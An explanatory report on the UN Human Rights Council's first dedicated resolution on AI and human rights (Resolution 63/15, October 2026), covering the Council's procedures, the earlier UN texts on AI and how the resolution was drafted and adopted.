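# The UN Human Rights Council's first resolution on artificial intelligence and human rights (October 2026)

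## The Human Rights Council and how its resolutions work

On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva, adopted Resolution 63/15, on the implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights. It was adopted without a vote because no member asked for one. The Council had addressed AI before in texts on digital technology generally, but this was its first detailed resolution devoted to AI. The Swiss news agency Keystone-ATS highlighted three points in a report published by La Télé as *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026): every stage of an AI system, from manufacture to use, must conform to international law; states must ban any application that does not honour human rights; and they should weigh the effects of AI on those rights when they draw up laws and regulations.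 These are the agency's paraphrases in French, and how closely they follow the resolution matters because the meaning of a UN text depends heavily on the choice and placement of its verbs.

AI affects human rights in many ordinary situations. Suppose a woman applies for a job online, and a program sorts the applications before anyone at the company reads them. The program uses her personal data, perhaps more than she knows she gave, which puts her privacy at stake. If its makers trained it on the firm's past hiring, it may rank her low because the firm seldom hired people like her, which is discrimination. The ranking also affects her chance of work. AI can affect freedom of expression too, for instance when software ranks or removes what people post, or when easily produced synthetic content makes it hard to know what is true. The UN Human Rights Council (2023) had already noted, in a resolution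 on privacy, that automated decisions made online can affect the rights people enjoy offline.

### The Council and the bodies around it

The UN General Assembly, in which all member states (now 193) sit, created the Council on 15 March 2006. The vote was 170 to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to a UN press release. The United States voted against it, objecting that the plan did too little to keep some of the world's worst human rights abusers off the Council. The Council replaced the Commission on Human Rights, which critics had called too politicised.

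The Council's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (resolution 60/251, 2006), sets the rules of membership. The Assembly elects each member individually by secret ballot, and a candidate needs the votes of a majority of all Assembly members. Terms last three years, and a state that has served two in a row must step down before it can stand again. Africa and Asia have 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, Western Europe and "other States" 7, and Eastern Europe 6. African and Asian states therefore have a majority, 26 of 47 seats, if they vote together. This is relevant to the AI resolution because Bangladesh and other states of the Global South led it, as Velez (2026) reports for the International Commission of Jurists in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*. The Assembly can also suspend a member for gross and systematic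 human rights violations, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. It suspended Libya in 2011 and Russia in 2022.

The Council meets at least three times a year, for at least ten weeks in total. Its 63rd session ran from 7 September to 7 October 2026 and produced 37 resolutions, of which, by Velez's count, nine concerned serious violations in particular countries. Resolution 63/15 is the fifteenth from that session. States without a seat cannot vote, but they can attend, speak and propose drafts. For example, Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay tabled the draft of the Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), which marks all six with an asterisk as non-members.

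The Human Rights Council is a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly. It deals only with human rights, whereas the Assembly can take up almost anything. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States had drafted and more than 120 other states backed, according to Mishra's (2024) report for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Agreement in the Council does not guarantee agreement in the Assembly. On 25 November 2026, seven weeks after the Council's Resolution 63/15, an Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote shows that many states have reservations about the UN's role in AI policy when the full membership can take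 part. It does not measure support for the Council's text, because the draft concerned the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI.

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), headed by Volker Türk in 2026, consists of officials rather than states. It monitors conditions in countries, gives advice, and writes the reports that the Council requests. Türk can also speak in his own name, and he goes further than the Council's 47 member governments are likely to go together. On the day the September session opened, he called for "red lines" for AI, meaning common safety limits, and for independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. He did not need any government's agreement to say this, and his words do not commit governments to anything.

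The Council also appoints independent experts, whom the UN calls special procedures, to follow one theme or country. At the end of 2024 there were 60 mandates, 46 on themes and 14 on countries, by the Council's official count. The Council's president appoints each expert with the members' approval. The experts write to governments about alleged abuses, advise on standards and report to the Council every year, according to CGLJ's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026). They may visit a country only if its government invites them. Eritrea has never had such a visit, according to *Key highlights* (2026), an account of the Council's summer session by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups.

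Some of the UN's work on AI and human rights comes from these experts. On 17 June 2026 the Council discussed a report on AI and freedom of expression by Irene Khan, its special rapporteur on that right, as the NGO GICJ (2026) recorded. But the experts are short of money. According to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint NGO statement at the end of the autumn session, cuts to reporting and resources now affect about one in four thematic mandates.

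Treaty bodies do similar work, but the Council did not create them. They are ten committees of independent experts, and the states that have joined the human rights treaties nominate and elect their members for renewable four-year terms, as the United Nations' *Human Rights Treaty Bodies* describes. Each committee draws its authority from its treaty, and a state answers to it only if it has joined that treaty.

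### Preamble, operative paragraphs and verbs

A UN resolution is grammatically one long sentence whose subject is the body that adopts it. The preamble gives reasons and context in unnumbered paragraphs, most of which open with a participle such as "Recalling" or "Recognizing". In each of the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, the body affirms, asks for or decides something, using a main verb in the present tense.

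The short main text of the UN Human Rights Council's resolution 5/1, *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council*, shows the whole pattern of a resolution. The Council, "Acting in compliance with the mandate" from the General Assembly and "Having considered the draft text" from the Council's own president, (1) "Adopts" that text and (2) "Decides" to send a draft resolution to the Assembly. All the rules are in an annex.

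Resolution 63/15 has the same structure on a larger scale. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, a fellow at Oxford, describes the resolution as having a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. He says the preamble includes the passage holding that human dignity and human agency "should remain central" to the design, use and governance of AI. In that position, the passage gives a reason for what follows but doesn't require anyone to act. It would be a demand on governments if it came after the words "Calls upon States to ensure that".

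The verbs differ in strength, by diplomatic custom more than by any formal rule. Five of them do much of the work.

"Recalls" is the mildest verb, since it refers to something that already exists without adding to it. The 2022 draft on military technology, tabled by six states, included an early paragraph "Recalling" the two International Covenants, the UN's main general treaties on human rights.

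When the Council "encourages" states to do something, they are free not to do it. For example, in a summer 2026 resolution on the funds that help poorer states take part in its reviews, the Council encouraged the least developed countries and small island states to participate, as CIVICUS reports. A state that did not participate would not have breached any obligation under the resolution.

"Calls upon" is a plain demand, usually to governments. In March 2026 the Council called on Iran to stop its "unprovoked attacks, threats and provocations" against neighbouring states at once and without conditions, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026). It would be hard to word a demand more sharply. Yet the verb gave the Council no means of making Iran comply. ("Urges" is generally a notch stronger, with the same limitation.)

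A clause that "requests" action sounds politer than one that "calls upon" someone to act, but it often achieves more in practice, because the Council mostly addresses requests to the UN's own staff and experts, and officials treat them as work to be done. In the summer of 2026, for example, the Council requested the High Commissioner to monitor how far the recommendations of an earlier inquiry into Myanmar had taken effect, a task CIVICUS welcomed.

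"Decides" is the strongest opening verb, and a body uses it for matters within its own power, such as setting up an inquiry, extending an expert's mandate or fixing a date for a debate. In the 2006 resolution that founded the Council, 15 of the 16 operative paragraphs open with "Decides", including the first, which establishes the Council. The exception is paragraph 13, on closing down the old Commission on Human Rights. The General Assembly used "Recommends" there because the Commission belonged to another UN organ, the Economic and Social Council.

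So it helps to check whom an operative paragraph addresses, as well as how forceful its verb is. According to Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the Council calls upon states to consider the implications of AI for human rights when they develop their own regulation. The effect of that call depends on each government. La Télé also reports that the Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027 and that an OHCHR report is due in a year. These are tasks within the UN, so they will probably happen whatever governments think of the rest of the resolution.

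The activities that Council resolutions mandate cost money, so a lack of funds probably limits which of them are carried out. In July 2025 the Council had to invite OHCHR to assess which of its mandated activities were still feasible given the UN's shortage of cash, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025). A year later, according to CIVICUS, budget constraints had cut OHCHR's monitoring work by half, although a recent General Assembly resolution might ease the pressure.

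### Why a resolution does not bind states

Council resolutions do not legally bind governments, however strong their verbs. The General Assembly resolution that set out the Council's powers in 2006 allows it to hold dialogues, review states' records, respond to emergencies and "make recommendations". Even on the development of international law, the Council may only make recommendations to the General Assembly. The 2006 resolution does not let the Council impose new legal duties on states or penalise those that disregard its recommendations.

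Each human rights treaty is legally separate, and every state is free to join it or stay out, according to the United Nations' *Fact Sheet 30* (2018). Joining normally takes two steps, according to UNDG's *What do they do?*, a UN guide to the treaty bodies. A government first signs the treaty, which shows political will, but it becomes legally bound only after a further formal act such as ratification. A state that did not sign can join later by a single act, accession. Once a state is bound, the treaty's committee has legal authority to monitor its conduct. A state can go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed. The United States signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1977 and China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and neither has ratified the one it signed.

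The two Covenants cover most of the rights at stake for the woman applying for a job. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, expression and equality before the law. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work and working conditions. A state that has joined the Covenants may well be in breach of them if the employer is a government ministry and its sorting program discriminates against her, and this was equally true before October 2026. If the state has joined neither, Resolution 63/15 does not create those obligations, though other treaties or its own constitution might.

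The Council can state publicly that existing law covers the new technology. Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, reads the resolution's first operative paragraphs as reaffirming that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. Such a statement makes it harder for a government that joined the Covenants before anyone sold hiring software to argue that its duties don't cover that software. Whether such resolutions can also become law over time is disputed separately.

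CIVICUS, whose members use Council resolutions, holds that the Council's decisions "continue to wield considerable power", particularly in fragile countries, and notes that in some places the Council's investigators offer victims their only credible route to redress. Most of that power comes from paragraphs in which the Council sends out investigators or keeps an expert in post. A thematic resolution, such as one on AI, has to work more slowly, through reports, debates and arguments that domestic courts, campaigners and civil servants can use.

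One Council procedure, the universal periodic review, covers every UN member, whichever treaties it has joined. Other states question each government about its human rights obligations and commitments, and they could ask about its use of AI. But the review depends on the government taking part. In ISHR's statement, NGOs complain of "persistent non-cooperation" by Nicaragua and the United States and propose that the Council respond by holding a debate.

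## Earlier UN texts on AI, and in what sense this one is the first

In his commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany calls Resolution 63/15 the Human Rights Council's first detailed resolution "dedicated only to the human rights impacts of AI systems". It was not the UN's first resolution on AI, and the Council had been addressing AI in resolutions on other subjects since 2019.

Others had used the word "first" before Shany. In July 2023 the Council adopted a resolution on new technologies with a long paragraph on AI. AFP called this the Council's "first look at the development of AI" in *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023). Eight months later, Khaleej Times reported that a senior US official had described a General Assembly resolution as the "first-ever truly global consensus document on AI".

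The UN Human Rights Council addressed AI nearly four years earlier than AFP reported. Its *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2019) has several paragraphs on AI. They recognise that AI could pose "serious risks to the right to privacy", particularly in facial recognition and the scoring of individuals, and could reinforce discrimination. The Council also asked the High Commissioner to hold a one-day expert seminar on AI and privacy and to write a report. The General Assembly had prompted this in December 2018 by inviting discussion of how machine learning, "sometimes referred to as artificial intelligence", affects privacy.

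The main UN texts up to October 2026 are these:

| Text | Subject | Place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| Council 41/11, July 2019 | New digital technologies | Not named |
| Council 42/15, September 2019 | Privacy | Several paragraphs and a request for a report |
| Council 47/23, July 2021 | New digital technologies | Not named |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | Ethics of AI | Whole text |
| Council 53/29, July 2023 | New digital technologies | One long operative paragraph, parts of the preamble |
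| Assembly 78/213, December 2023 | Digital technologies and human rights | Three of 22 operative paragraphs |
| Assembly 78/265, March 2024 | AI for sustainable development | Whole text |
| Assembly 78/311, July 2024 | Building countries' capacity in AI | Whole text |
| Council 59/11, July 2025 | New digital technologies | A clause on unlawful applications |
| Assembly 79/325, August 2025 | A scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | Whole text |
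| Council 63/15, October 2026 | AI and human rights | Whole text |

### The Council's four resolutions on new technologies

The Council's resolutions of 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 on new technologies all have the same title. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea sponsored all four and led the work in at least 2023 and 2025.

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019) does not mention AI. The Council observed that the effects of rapid technological change "are not fully understood". It asked its Advisory Committee, its expert research body, to write a report "from within existing resources", and scheduled a panel discussion.

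The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021) also does not mention AI, but it uses some of the vocabulary that later texts apply to AI. The preamble refers to "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" and lists rights at risk, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly. The Council asked OHCHR to consult experts on technical standards and on how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 text on states' duties and companies' responsibilities. This was the only one of the four resolutions that went to a vote, and it passed by 44 to 0, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. Bangladesh, which later helped lead the AI resolution, voted in favour.

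By the summer of 2023 ChatGPT had been public for some months, and the six leading states chose to concentrate on AI. Global Partners Digital, which gave written input and followed the negotiations, describes the changes in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023). ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* confirms that AI had not appeared by name in the series before.

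The main addition in the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) is its third operative paragraph, where the Council highlighted the need to respect human rights "throughout the lifecycle" of AI systems and named six matters for particular attention. On protection from harm, it listed safety, impact assessments, due diligence (finding and preventing harm to people's rights), remedies and human oversight. On discrimination, it asked that training data be "accurate, relevant and representative" and audited for bias. The other four matters are transparency, the handling of data, states' capacity to enforce rules, and research into how AI systems can avoid spreading disinformation and hate speech.

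The point on transparency introduced "adequate explainability" of decisions that AI supports. For the woman whose job application a program ranked low, this would mean that she, or someone acting for her, could find out what lowered her rank. But the Council did not define "adequate", and it tied the standard to "the various levels of human rights risks", so less explanation would be required for a system that poses lower risks. The paragraph also opens with "Highlights the importance", which is much weaker than "Calls upon States" because it does not demand anything of anyone.

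Global Partners Digital called the life-cycle language a "key win". It regretted that the Council had not explicitly required safeguards before a system comes into use, or recommended halting or banning systems incompatible with human rights law, as OHCHR had in 2021. As a compromise, the preamble states that certain applications of AI "present an unacceptable risk to human rights". Global Partners Digital treats behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples, but the resolution does not name the unacceptable applications. It describes these two as uses that "can entail serious risks" without proper safeguards.

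The states leading these resolutions lost some support in 2023. The Council adopted that year's text without a vote, but China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus, and China's representative complained of "controversial content", AFP reported. The Council had listed India as a sponsor of the 2019 draft, and India had voted for the 2021 resolution.

The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) again passed without a vote. Introducing it, South Korea's representative said that the UN's work on the subject was overlapping, contradictory and poorly coordinated, according to the Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025). The resolution's remedies were regular meetings of the UN bodies concerned, a meeting with companies, academics and civil society, and a study of the duties of states and the responsibilities of companies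 across the life cycle of technologies. The estimated cost was $107,200.

Czechia's delegate also welcomed the 2025 text's call to refrain from using AI applications that "were impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", language which the sponsors had taken from a General Assembly resolution. Campaigners had failed to get such a call two years earlier. China objected to using wording on which states had reached no consensus, but joined the consensus on the text as a whole. It had abstained in 2021 and dissociated itself in 2023.

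On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published a study of states' obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The study matches the 2025 request and focuses on due diligence. The states that negotiated Resolution 63/15 that autumn therefore had a recent legal analysis from the UN's human rights office.

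### UNESCO and the General Assembly

The oldest text in the table that deals only with AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in Paris in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, but it says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, which gives some support to the US official's later claim of a first "truly global" text.

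In December 2023, about five months after the Council's resolution, the General Assembly used stronger language on AI in *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). Most of the text's paragraphs concern other matters, such as encryption, internet shutdowns and disinformation, but those on AI use "Calls upon" where the Council had used "Highlights". The Assembly called upon states and others to carry out regular human rights impact assessments throughout a system's life cycle, ensure human oversight and promote explainability. It also called upon them to "refrain from or cease" using applications that cannot comply with human rights law, until adequate safeguards are in place. This is the source of the language that Czechia welcomed in 2025.

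The US-led resolution 78/265 of March 2024 was the Assembly's first devoted to AI, and it passed without a vote, as Mishra reported. It concerns safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and covers only systems "in the non-military domain". It repeats the "refrain from or cease" clause. But in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, a group of NGOs regretted that the Assembly had not sufficiently included the protection of human rights in its account of sustainable development. They also objected to presenting AI as the answer to problems, such as climate change, where they saw the real obstacle as a lack of political will.

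China led its own resolution in July 2024, on international cooperation to build countries' capacity in AI, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote. The two leading AI powers had each taken a text on AI through the full UN membership within four months of each other, but neither text was mainly about human rights.

In September 2024, governments then agreed the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of principles and commitments on digital technology, at the Summit of the Future in New York. According to Telecom Live's *AI and the global rights mandate*, the Compact led to two new institutions. In resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts summarize the evidence on the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to govern it.

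Telecom Live also says that resolution 79/325 "explicitly prohibits" technologies that facilitate mass surveillance. This is very doubtful, because the resolution's purpose was to create two bodies and the Assembly has no general power to outlaw a technology. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* says nearly the opposite, naming military and surveillance uses as gaps in the UN's approach.

In 2026, the panel issued a preliminary report and the Dialogue took place for the first time. According to Shany, the preamble of Resolution 63/15 refers to both, and he groups the panel's report with the Global Digital Compact as a source of "language on human rights". The panel did not exist when the Council last adopted a resolution on new technologies. Citing it in the preamble does not endorse its findings or give it a role in carrying out the resolution.

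### Other Council texts that touch on AI

Outside the new-technologies series, the Council has mostly dealt with AI where it affects a particular right or group. In its privacy resolution of October 2023, the Council acknowledged the need for due diligence in the design, sale and use of technologies that involve AI. In April 2025 it adopted a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders, people who work to protect the rights of others. More than 50 countries backed it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *UN resolution to protect human-rights defenders* (2025). In that resolution, the Council called on governments not to use facial recognition for mass surveillance. ISHR noted that it also has its own "refrain from or cease" clause, covering AI applications and spyware.

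Two more texts followed in the summer of 2026. The draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026) had 40 sponsors, all but six of them European. It repeats the "refrain from or cease" clause and encourages states to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks and labels. The Council adopted it without a vote and asked OHCHR for a study of how AI spreads disinformation, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026).

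The other summer text was a resolution on freedom of opinion and expression, which the Council adopted on 6 July, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*. Here too the Council requested a study, asking OHCHR to examine new threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI, and the laws that governments pass in response. Including those laws is sensible, since a badly drafted law against AI-generated falsehoods can silence legitimate speech.

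At the autumn session China presented a resolution on accessibility on behalf of 47 countries, and the Council adopted it by consensus on 5 October, the day before it adopted Resolution 63/15. On AI, Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) reports the Chinese ambassador as saying that the resolution calls on countries to put innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security first when they develop digital technologies, so that more people can use them. This is a sponsor's summary from China's state news agency, and it is a poor guide to how much of the resolution concerns AI.

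On 6 October the Council also adopted its first resolution on the rights of women and girls in relation to digital technologies, La Télé reported. In it, the Council tells states to prevent gender-based violence facilitated by these technologies. La Télé's report does not mention AI in connection with this resolution, but the subjects overlap. In its disinformation resolution that summer, the Council had already linked synthetic media with efforts to drive women out of public life.

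Two further resolutions are better left off the list. They concern transitional justice, the trials, truth commissions and reparations through which a society deals with past atrocities. In a statement of 7 October, reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *The impact of AI on human rights*, the Swiss government introduced them under a heading about AI and suggested that the technology could matter a great deal for transitional justice, but this does not show that either resolution mentions AI.

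### What is new and what is repeated

Much of Resolution 63/15, as Shany summarises it, repeats what states had already agreed. Explainability, accountability, due diligence, impact assessment and remedies are all in the Council's 2023 resolution. Human oversight dates from 2021, although the new preamble has "meaningful human oversight" where the 2021 and 2023 texts have only "human oversight". The Council had already recognised the need to apply human rights law to the design, development and deployment of machine learning in its 2019 privacy resolution. Many earlier texts also contain calls like the reported one to ban applications that do not honour human rights, the first being the Assembly's resolution of December 2023.

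Repeating earlier language has some value to those who rely on these texts, because a government that accepted a phrase in 2023 and again in 2025 will find it awkward to call the phrase controversial in 2026. But a safeguard in Resolution 63/15 may be repeated from an earlier text, so its presence is not by itself evidence of progress.

The NGOs in ISHR's statement welcomed the recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to work, health and education. The Council had already recognised this in 2023, and Global Partners Digital had praised it then. The other points the NGOs welcomed are more plausibly new. In 2023 the Council mentioned the environment only as something AI could help to protect, but it now recognises that AI systems can harm the environment. It also acknowledges that the development of AI, and the wealth this creates, are highly concentrated.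 The 2023 text dealt with unequal access to technology, but not with who owns it or profits from it. According to Shany's summary, the new resolution also expresses concern for languages with few digital resources and calls for technology transfer and access to open models.

Resolution 63/15 may be weaker on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association than the earlier texts. In 2021 and 2023, the Council named these freedoms among the rights at risk, but the NGOs complain that the new resolution does not sufficiently address them.

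The leadership also changed. Bangladesh and other states of the Global South led Resolution 63/15, which had 13 co-sponsors by Shany's count. The 2025 resolution on new technologies had 40 sponsors when the draft was submitted, about three quarters of them European, according to the Council's list. Another 21 joined later.

The clearest change is that the Council now has a separate debate and report on AI, which it used to discuss under privacy, disinformation or technology in general. The older requests still stand, so OHCHR's studies on disinformation and on free expression are due at the 67th session, some months after its report under Resolution 63/15. All three will cover AI. Global Partners Digital warned in 2023 of duplicated effort "in an already overcrowded field".

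## How the resolution was drafted and adopted without a vote

The Council adopted Resolution 63/15 only six weeks after Bangladesh described its planned draft to other delegations on 24 August 2026. But diplomats in Geneva had been discussing since 2024 what the Council itself should do about AI.

### The discussions of 2024

In February 2024 the Council's president, Omar Zniber of Morocco, appointed the ambassadors of The Gambia, Luxembourg and South Korea to lead talks on new technologies, AI and the digital divide (unequal access to these technologies). As co-facilitators, they could consult widely but not make decisions. In April the Human Rights Council co-facilitators (2024) gave the president a discussion paper on how the Council could promote an approach to AI based on human rights. In July, *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (Human Rights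 Council co-facilitators, 2024) set out eight draft recommendations.

Several of these ideas relied on procedures the Council already had. For example, governments would report on AI in their periodic reviews, and the Council's independent experts would consider it within their existing mandates. Two other ideas went beyond existing procedures. The co-facilitators encouraged states to prepare a resolution setting up a task force with members from inside and outside government. It would bring together the Council's scattered work on digital technology and monitor AI from a human rights perspective. The co-facilitators also suggested exploring a new special procedure, an independent expert on new technologies and AI.

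Zniber held a high-level discussion in early September 2024, 19 days before the Summit of the Future. He asked delegations to assess the recommendations constructively, according to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, told them that none of the top 100 computing centres capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

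It is hard to show that these talks led to Resolution 63/15. None of the three co-facilitating states belongs to the group that wrote the resolution, and that group did not aim to create new institutions.

### The core group and its draft

A resolution's core group is the states that draft it, lead the negotiations and present the text. A Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026), drawing on a press note from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, names eight members: Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. Velez's description of the leaders as states of the Global South fits all of these except Austria and Greece, which belong to the European Union. Austria is the only one of the eight that Global Partners Digital (2023) also lists in the core group for the 2023 resolution on new technologies.

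Bangladesh announced the draft at the Council's organizational meeting, where states set out their plans for the coming session. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*, Bangladesh's delegate first described AI's potential to contribute to human rights and development, then the concerns that arise when AI influences decisions about individuals. The stated objective was a "balanced and forward-looking text that can be adopted by consensus". Egypt also promised a balanced approach.

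Aiming for consensus from the start tends to limit what a resolution can contain. Any of the Council's 47 members can ask for a vote, so sponsors who want to avoid one have reason to soften or drop wording that a member strongly opposes, and to reuse wording that governments have accepted before. That may be why so much of Resolution 63/15 is familiar.

Bangladesh also told the meeting that the initiative was "not intended to duplicate existing processes or to create parallel mechanisms". This left little room for a task force or a new expert of the kind discussed in 2024. Money was probably one reason, as a proposal for another body would have been difficult to defend when OHCHR was short of funds. Earlier in the same meeting, the Deputy High Commissioner, Awa Dabo, had reported that OHCHR's regular budget for 2026 was $221 million, about $25 million less than in 2025, and that the office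 had so far received around 80% of it. The office had been unable to organize that month's session of the Council's Advisory Committee.

South Korea spoke later for the core group of the new-technologies resolutions. It planned a joint statement on new technologies, including AI, which would stress "coherence across the Council's work" and the use of existing processes and resources. It also said that it and its partners would hold back a separate resolution on local government until September 2027, and hoped that others would continue their efforts to streamline the Council's work. South Korea did not mention Bangladesh's draft, but Bangladesh may well have taken the appeal for coherence as a hint, since it came soon after the draft was announced and South Korea's group had covered the same subject since 2023.

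Two weeks later, Arete News wrote of "competing proposals" on AI reaching the Council, but there is little evidence of a real contest. Armenia was preparing its resolution on women and girls in relation to digital technologies. Australia and Timor-Leste were working on one about national human rights institutions, the independent public bodies that monitor rights within a country, and wanted it to focus on the digital space, including AI. These plans overlapped with Bangladesh's, but a state could support all three. Austria belonged to both core groups, which also suggests that the two groups could work together.

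### From the draft to the adoption

The session opened on 7 September, and sponsors had until 1 p.m. on 24 September to submit their drafts. Before then, core groups normally hold informal consultations, where delegations and NGOs comment on the draft, often paragraph by paragraph. Bangladesh promised an "open, inclusive, and transparent" process. The dates of its consultations and the earlier versions of its text have not been found.

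After a draft is submitted, other states can propose written amendments, and the sponsors can revise the wording orally until it is adopted. Shany's commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI links to the resolution in the UN's document series for drafts, so the version he summarises might not include any oral changes made on 6 October.

Shany counts 13 co-sponsors, the states that formally put their names to the text, from four of the UN's five regional groups. The eight states in the core group also come from four regional groups: Algeria and Egypt from the African group; Bangladesh, Kuwait and Nepal from the Asian group; Guyana from the Latin American and Caribbean group; and Austria and Greece from the Western European group. If all eight co-sponsored their own text, as core groups normally do, none of the 13 came from the fifth group, Eastern Europe. That would be a marked change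 from the 2025 resolution on new technologies, whose sponsors in the Human Rights Council's list include Albania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Poland, Romania and Ukraine.

On 6 October the Council adopted the resolution without a vote, and Bangladesh's mission called this "an important milestone", bdnews24.com reported. No official record of the meeting has been found, so it is unclear what the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, India or Japan said about the text, whether anyone proposed amendments, and whether any state distanced itself from a particular paragraph. Summary records can take weeks to appear; the Council issued the one for its meeting of 7 July 2025 on 12 August.

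These details could matter, judging by the adoption of the new-technologies resolution in July 2023. The official result, adoption without a vote, did not show states' differing positions. Belgium's ambassador, speaking for the European Union, praised the text's emphasis on protective measures, due diligence and human oversight, according to Morocco World News. The US ambassador, Michele Taylor, called it a step forward. China and India, however, dissociated themselves from the consensus, letting the text pass while putting on record that they were not part of the agreement. AFP explained that countries sometimes do this when they have reservations but "do not want to rock the boat".

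### What adoption without a vote proves

The Council usually adopts texts without a vote. In the summer of 2026 it adopted 25 of the 28 texts it considered by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). In the spring it did so for 28 of 38, according to the group's *Report on the 61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Resolutions on particular countries are among those more likely to divide the members. In the autumn, as Velez notes, the Council had to vote on renewing its investigations into Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. A general text on AI that promised no new institutions had a good chance of passing without a vote.

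Consensus is still some evidence of agreement, because a single member can force a vote, as happened with the new-technologies resolution in 2021. In October 2026 no member of the Council objected strongly enough to request one. But a government may have stayed silent because it supported the text, because the text required little of it, or because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Bangladesh and its partners.

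The number of co-sponsors is a better measure of active support, and by that measure the AI resolution looks weaker. It had 13, compared with 40 initial sponsors for the 2025 text on new technologies and 47 countries behind China's accessibility resolution. All three passed without a vote. The comparison is a little unfair to Bangladesh, whose group was presenting its resolution for the first time and had only weeks to collect signatures, while the new-technologies group had been working since 2019. Other states may also have added their names later, as happened in 2025.

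The consensus also covers only the Council's 47 members. The other 146 UN member states had no say in whether to hold a vote.

### The United States and the Council

The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, was one of those 146. It opposed the Council's creation but later joined, left in 2018 in the middle of a term, and held a seat again from 2022 to 2024. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to US participation. US non-cooperation with the periodic review, which the NGOs in ISHR's statement complain about, is consistent with this withdrawal.

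So US silence in the Council's decision of 6 October cannot count as consent. The US is also still interested in what UN human rights texts say. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026), it recently made a concerted effort to water down UN drafts that refer to the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation and gender identity, or the International Criminal Court.

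The United States used to take a very different position on AI at the UN. It welcomed the Council's 2023 resolution and led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. Mishra reported that the Assembly used that resolution to highlight the protection of human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI.

### The General Assembly committee's vote in November

Seven weeks after the Council's decision, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance introduced by Russia, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee deals with economic and financial questions and includes all 193 member states. EconoTimes, drawing on a UN press release, dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian state media reported the result at 06:31 Moscow time that day, when it was still 24 November in New York. The committee's approval is only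 a recommendation to the full Assembly, which then decides whether to adopt the resolution.

Under the draft, the Assembly would affirm that the UN has a role in convening governments to discuss how non-military AI can serve development. The draft also supports the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The Assembly had already created both, so the draft appeared to contain little to dispute.

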